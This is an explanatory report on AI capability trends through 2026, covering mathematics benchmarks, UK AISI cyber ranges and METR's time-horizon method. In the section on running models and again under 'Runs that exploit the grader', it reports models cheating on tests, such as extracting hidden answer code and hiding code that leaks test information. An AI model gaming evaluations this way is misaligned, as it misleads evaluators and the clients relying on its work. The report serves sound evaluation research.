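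The table omits several results from between May and September 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented on 19 July and credited to work with the model Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September AI solved the last remaining problem in Tier 4, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

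The steps use different success rates. The entries for GSM8K, MATH and Tier 4 are scores of over 90% on a fixed set of problems, while the entries for the two famous problems are single successes, which usually come long before reliable performance. This is why AI settled a well-known open conjecture four months before it mastered a set of problems with known answers. The 44 months start with a score of over 90% and end with a single success, so the transition looks shorter than it would at a constant success rate.

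It is hard to say how much shorter, because there is no count of all the open problems that AI has tried to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao, whose 2026 lecture Adamczewski and Bloom quote, said that such evidence has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". People announce the problems that AI solves but not the ones it doesn't. They often leave out how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost and how much a human mathematician guided the work. It can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

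Adamczewski and Bloom measured how often AI models could solve open Erdős problems. They used a fixed list of 68 that were still open in August 2026 and gave five models up to $300 per problem, with no human help. A solution counted only if the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

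The 3% figure is low partly because of how the problems were selected. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and AI had already solved some of the easier Erdős problems, so they were no longer in the pool. Like the earlier tests, this one was designed to be beyond most of what AI can currently do, so a jump in the score next year should be interpreted with the same caution. Still, 3% is far below 50%, and it is the best available estimate of how often AI can solve a hard open problem that someone else has picked.

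Research questions that mathematicians have already answered fall between the Olympiad and the Erdős problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten such problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven right for $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on top of it, got nine right for $1,888. In the previous round, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model tested then each solved two fewer, at higher cost.

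*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven out of ten in that previous round, in June 2026. Ten problems is a small sample, and each round uses new ones, so a gain of two could be luck. But AI was solving more than half of them 11 months after the Olympiad gold. AI therefore went from the top of school mathematics to an advanced level in about a year, if "advanced" means proving results that professional mathematicians have recently proved themselves. It hasn't yet met the stricter standard of solving difficult open problems more often than not.

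The proofs also had faults that a correctness score doesn't measure. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and found the writing generally weak.

### Cybersecurity: from apprentice to expert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, grades its cybersecurity tasks by how much skill and experience a person would need to complete them. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years.

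In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by about October 2025 they completed half. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. No model had done so before April 2025, and by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

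Going by first successes, AI took roughly two years or less to get from apprentice to expert level, which would take a person at least nine years. At a 50% success rate, the interval seems even shorter, about six months from October 2025 to April 2026. The six-month figure is probably too low, because in AISI's April results, models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on apprentice-level tasks and 50 million on expert-level ones. Models do better with more tokens, so they might have passed 50% on apprentice tasks a good deal earlier with a higher limit.

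Progress also seems to have sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Expert-level tasks of this kind test one skill at a time, but breaking into a real company takes many steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range it tested in 2025 had nine stages. Of the first three, models increasingly completed the easiest but rarely completed the other two.

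| Date | Result on AISI's ranges |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview takes over a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | AISI reports that a newer version does so in 6 of 10, and completes a second range in 3 of 10 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into a hardened network in 12 of 12 attempts |

The April network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed at the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later the newer version completed that range as well.

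AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the toughest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The technology journalist Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that creating and hardening this range was five months' work. All of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts succeeded, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. The head of AISI, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

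About seven months passed between the first success on a weakly defended network and reliable success on a hardened one. The actual interval may be shorter, because GPT-6 Astra came out in September, before AISI ran the test. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the ability appeared between those two models. Results on Zero Energy went from failure to reliable success with no period of partial success, so they can't narrow the timing further.

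The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had said in April that it wanted to test models against active monitoring and real-time response. A range with active defenders would be a more advanced threshold, and the November result doesn't show that AI has met it.

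Attacks on real products have also proved harder. The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, so the labels people chose don't match how difficult the challenges are for AI. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra reached a 50% success rate only in the Easy category.

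## How is the length of the tasks AI can finish measured?

How long a benchmark stays useful depends largely on how hard its designers made it. METR's time horizon avoids much of this problem because it measures every task by how long it takes a human. It can therefore compare models from very different years, whereas no ordinary test would usefully measure both GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that managed tasks of about two seconds, and the models of 2026.

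Task length is a sensible thing to measure because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original research. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore produce a large gain in the length of task an agent can finish. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would finish a 69-step task about half the time, since 0.99^69 is roughly 0.5. If its error rate per step were halved to 0.5%, it would finish a 138-step task about half the time.

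Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### Choosing the tasks

The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time per task | Content |
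|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a programmer's work, such as picking the right file |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended engineering problems from machine-learning research |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because even the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which was too long to distinguish between models from before 2023. The researchers finished writing the SWAA tasks before they saw any AI attempt them. They wanted the HCAST tasks to be realistic work that most people with a few years of experience could do, unlike the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, who tried to make their questions as hard as possible.

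Every task comes with instructions, any files needed and a program that scores the result. The program marks some results as right or wrong and gives others a score between 0 and 1, with METR setting the threshold for success. At least one person has completed each of the 170 tasks. METR keeps most of the tasks private to prevent leaks.

Automatic scoring makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, but it limits METR to self-contained tasks with a clear definition of success. Few of these tasks require any of the unwritten knowledge that an employee in the middle of a large project relies on heavily.

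### Timing people

METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. For the March 2025 paper, it drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most were by professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work as quickly as they can.

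People often failed the longer tasks. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the very short SWAA tasks. To calculate how long a task takes, METR ignores the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. This average suits a logarithmic scale and gives a single very slow person less influence than the ordinary average does. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

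Paying experts to spend days on a task is expensive, and many experts fail, so METR has estimated the length of some tasks instead of measuring it. By January 2026, its collection included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of them. The time horizons of the best models depend heavily on these long tasks, but the doubling time seems less sensitive to them. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% after allowing for uncertainty in the human times.

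### Running the models

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, METR adds a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results to it. METR first tests the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. It then runs the agent six separate times on each task in the main set, with limits on how much text the agent can process and how long it can take.

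This produces roughly a thousand runs. In principle they take about a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and some results need checking by hand. The reviewers look for runs in which the model ran out of its text allowance too early or got a good score by cheating.

Cheating has become a serious problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it cheated.

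### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of how often the agent succeeded. It uses them to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword tasks, for example, don't dominate the result.

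For example, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. As tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a collection of forum posts, METR put the length of task that GPT-5 completes 80% of the time at 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve. With natural logarithms, an 80% chance requires β(log 137 − log 25) to equal log 4, so β is about 0.81.

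For a task that takes a person 56 minutes, log 137 − log 56 is about 0.89. Multiplying by β gives 0.73, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.73)) is about 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths, including those of some tasks described earlier.

| Human time | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 56 minutes | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

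The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An eight-hour task is about three and a half times as long as GPT-5's horizon, but the model still has about a one in four chance of finishing it, according to the curve.

The formula assumes that each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor, so going from 2 minutes to 4 reduces them as much as going from 2 hours to 4. The evidence that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes contradicts that assumption. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible one and got estimates that better predicted results left out of the calculation. METR's simpler curve is easier to understand and reproduce, but its predicted success rate at a particular length is only approximate.

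### What the time horizon doesn't mean

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go and need to look up less. An agent could also run for days without having a long time horizon if it only repeated a short job.

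A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but retrying did not help GPT-5 on the tasks it always failed.

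The horizon does not measure the share of jobs AI could do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI could replace most people who work eight-hour days. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer, and an experienced employee gets more done in the same time. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that a program cannot score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for task length.

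### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure the trend, METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. For any two models, the calculation is

doubling time = time between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings in 32 months, which gives a doubling time of just under five months. METR's trend line also includes all the leading models in between, so its doubling time differs somewhat.

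METR found that exponential growth fitted the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, or hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. It also considered an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off, but saw no sign of a slowdown. Without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

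METR has published three main sets of results.

| Results | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026, with much longer tasks | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

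A difference of a few months in doubling time compounds. After two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 100.

#### March 2025: seven months

The best model in the March 2025 paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of around 50 minutes. The seven-month doubling time was for the whole period from GPT-2 onwards, and the researchers suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. They checked whether the result depended on the very short tasks they had written themselves. Without those tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

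#### January 2026: 131 days

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a larger set, which adds 73 tasks, removes 15 and revises 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or revised tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat on them.

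The seven-month doubling time covers models since 2019, while the 131-day figure covers only models since 2023, so the drop isn't necessarily a sudden acceleration. METR didn't retest any models from before 2023. When it combined the old results for those models with the new results for later ones, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks alone. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. So about half of the drop from 196 to 131 days came from leaving out the earlier years, and the other half from changing the tasks.

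New tasks could change the trend because they didn't affect all models equally. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, and it considers the new set better overall. The 95% confidence interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which overlaps with the old interval of 129 to 211 days.

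The 89-day figure for models since 2024 is the fastest rate in the table, but it is based on fewer models and a shorter period, so it is probably the one most easily distorted by a single unusual model.

#### November 2026: 3.6 months

The 228 tasks soon proved too few. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. On 20 November it published a major update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement, at which models did worse.

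Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the two figures from January. The update therefore shows rapid growth continuing to much longer tasks, but it isn't clear evidence that growth sped up during 2026. The original finding was a doubling time of seven months, though Newsroom America and Faisal both give it as four. Four months is close to the January result for models since 2023.

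### The milestones so far

These are the 50% time horizons of some leading models. The figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from the original tasks, the figures for GPT-4 through Claude Mythos Preview come from the January 2026 set, and the last figure comes from the November update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
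| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
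| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The same model can have several published horizons, because METR recalculates them when it changes the tasks. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes, the figure used in the example above, to 3 hours 34 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which matches the estimate from the older tasks. For o3, Kwa and colleagues gave about 110 minutes in the later, conference version of their paper, while the estimate on the new tasks is 121 minutes.

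Changes in the statistics also affect the estimates. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. In early March, it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon as about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the exact number literally because the tasks could barely distinguish between models at that level.

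With those reservations, the table shows that AI went from finishing 3.5-minute tasks to finishing one-hour tasks in 23 months, between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then reached tasks of about a working week in roughly 19 months, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. If a working week is 40 hours, task length grew 17-fold in the first interval and 40-fold in the second. However, the second increase is based on results from different sets of tasks and on estimates of how long the longest tasks take people.

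AI may also have reached some of these lengths earlier than the dates in the table. METR doesn't test every important model, and it often publishes results some time after a model's release. For instance, its mid-2026 list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A missing model could make a milestone look later than it was and the interval before it look longer.

### The 80% time horizon

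METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, because few people would hand important work to someone who fails half the time. This horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success on the same curve is 80%. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon because the predicted chance of success is higher for shorter tasks.

How much shorter depends on β. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula and solving for t gives

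80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 4^(1/β)

GPT-5's β is 0.81, which gives a divisor of about 5.5, so its 50% horizon of 137 minutes corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. A larger β would make the curve steeper and the two horizons closer. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon.

The gap is wide because length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. The agent in the earlier example, which gets each step right 99% of the time, would finish 69-step tasks half the time and 22-step tasks 80% of the time, a ratio of about three. Real models have shown a ratio nearer five. A collection of real tasks includes some short ones that a model can't do and some long ones that it can do easily. These exceptions make the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer, so to reach 80% success an agent needs tasks short enough that it can do most of the unusually hard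 ones too.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 4 minutes | 37 seconds | About 6 |
| GPT-5, as first measured | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first measured | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The large gap for Claude Opus 4.6 could mean that the newest models could do some very long tasks without having become equally dependable on shorter ones. But the figures predate METR's correction, and the 50% horizon was highly uncertain because there were so few long tasks. A somewhat lower 50% horizon would bring the ratio much closer to the usual range.

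Some uses need much higher reliability than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99%, for example, gives a horizon of about half a minute. Faulty tasks would also ruin the measurement. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible because of an error, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and no model would have a 99% horizon. METR hasn't measured horizons at higher success rates, but it expects them to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace.

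The 50% horizon reached an hour in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizon reached an hour a year later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

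## How reliable is the task-length trend?

METR could be badly wrong about one model's time horizon and still be about right about the growth rate. Suppose it had overestimated how long people need by the same factor, k, on every task. Every horizon would then be k times too long, but the doubling time depends only on the ratio between horizons, so the error cancels:

log₂(k × later horizon ÷ (k × earlier horizon)) = log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

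Errors that affect some models more than others don't cancel.

### How precisely METR can rate one model

The estimated horizon for a single model can be imprecise. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. That gap equals nearly 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days, or 13 months at the more recent figure of 3.6 months per doubling.

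The interval is lopsided, running from a little under half the best estimate to five and a half times it. METR's longest tasks at the time took people about 30 hours, so it could not observe a model failing at 66-hour tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, the top of the interval for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. A month later, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the larger collection, so its interval was wide again.

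The two models' intervals overlap, but that is weak evidence that they were equally capable, because both attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy set would have raised both horizons. We can therefore be more confident that Opus 4.6 was the better model than that it could handle a ten-hour task.

### How much a few tasks matter

In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and tasks of the same length differ in subject and messiness. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

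METR also recalculated the horizons without its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from RE-Bench, the small set of machine-learning research problems. On four of those problems, Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%.

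Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench were probably genuine, rather than the result of seeing the published solutions in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. Its high scores still gave a few problems of one type a large influence over the result.

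Running a model again on the same task adds much less information than running it on a new one. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The type of curve METR uses would have predicted about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. As an experiment, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

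METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that improves only on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% horizon.

### Errors in the human times

METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks had no valid measured time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. To check such estimates, METR looked at tasks that had both an estimate and successful human attempts, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Measured times vary too, with 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three.

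With random errors of this size, the tasks that appear longest will include a disproportionate number whose length METR overestimated, just as the highest scores on an exam include more than their share of lucky guesses. The horizons of the best models depend on those tasks, so METR's estimates of these horizons are probably too high.

METR tried to correct for this by adding more random errors to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to what they would be with no errors. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. For models before Opus 4.5, the errors made little difference to the 50% horizon.

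| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | About 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these results fall within the original confidence interval, though the last is at the bottom of it. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than the lopsided interval suggests.

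The obvious remedy is to time more people, but that is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If about half of the attempts failed, as on METR's existing longer tasks, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, getting one successful attempt would cost around $16,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such tasks, since some would have to leave their jobs.

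### Runs that exploit the grader

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, in its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass later.

METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises the figure to more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This 24-fold gap is about 4.6 doublings, or some 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days, and is larger than the whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the higher figure is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

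Leaving out the disputed runs doesn't solve the problem, because it discards data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer. For anyone who wants to rely on an AI's work, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because an AI that passes the tests by finding out the answers hasn't written the program the client asked for. But the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours may understate what it could do. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat.

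More frequent cheating by newer models could also distort the growth rate. If METR catches the cheating, its usual rule lowers newer models' horizons more than those of older models, so progress looks slower than it is. Cheating that METR misses makes progress look faster than it is.

### How stable the growth rate is

The choice of tasks has already changed the measured growth rate once. With METR's January 2026 task set, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which shortens the time needed for a tenfold increase in task length from 18 months to just over 14. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days.

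The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the interval describes how much the result might vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set, some with revisions. Replacing every task could have changed the doubling time more.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this seems to have made little difference. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

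Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect individual horizons. METR's standard method treats each human time as exact. In an analysis posted on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for small numbers of attempts, for people who failed, and for tasks whose length METR had estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, or less than two weeks for a doubling time of 131 days.

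The horizons themselves changed much more. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the 131-day rate. Including the uncertainty in these times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after ten hours would presumably have needed more than ten hours to finish, but METR leaves that attempt out of its average, so hard tasks probably look shorter than they are. This increase may partly offset METR's correction for random errors, which lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third.

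A rough calculation shows why the growth rate is steadier than the horizon estimates. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 35 months, a doubling time of 4.6 months. With the corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 and GPT-4's horizon unchanged, the doubling time becomes 5.0 months. The correction cuts the latest horizon by 36% but lengthens the doubling time by only 9%, because the horizon doubled more than seven times between the two models.

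METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a potentially important bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If the people who did the longest tasks work twice as fast as those who did the shortest, a task that METR recorded as 12 hours would take the weaker group 24. Measuring every task by the weaker group's speed would then add one doubling between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. The doubling time would fall from 4.6 months to about 4.0, so AI would have progressed faster than METR's figures suggest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

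The exponential trend doesn't depend on METR's particular success curve. According to a comment on *how to game the metr plot*, many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce exponential growth in horizons. But a good fit to past results doesn't settle what happens next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth patterns to the January 2026 data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

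### Does "exponential" describe AI or the ruler?

A more basic objection from some critics is that no scale of AI capability has equal units. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Without a scale like that for capability, we can often tell which of two models is better, but not by how much. It is also unclear what it means for capability to grow exponentially or to accelerate.

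The other common scales have this problem too. Someone who gets six out of ten maths questions right isn't necessarily 50% better at maths than someone who gets four right. Elo ratings work for games, but programming and research have no opponent to beat. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the distance between two models depends on Epoch AI's assumed formula for relating capability to test scores.

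Critics argue that the human working time used to measure time horizons may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. A schoolchild might need a minute for one problem, an hour for a moderately harder one, and weeks of study for the next. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time people need, an AI that improves at a constant pace will have a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. The exponential curve would then come from how much people slow down on harder problems.

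METR's tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, a span of about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across these doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. An AI that solved another 6% of the tasks every four months would be making linear progress if the tasks were scored like an ordinary test, but its horizon on METR's chart would double every four months.

Treating hours as amounts of capability also leads to odd conclusions. The horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a gain of about 6 hours 40 minutes. By that measure, Anthropic made a bigger advance in two and a half months than the whole field had made in its history up to Opus 4.5.

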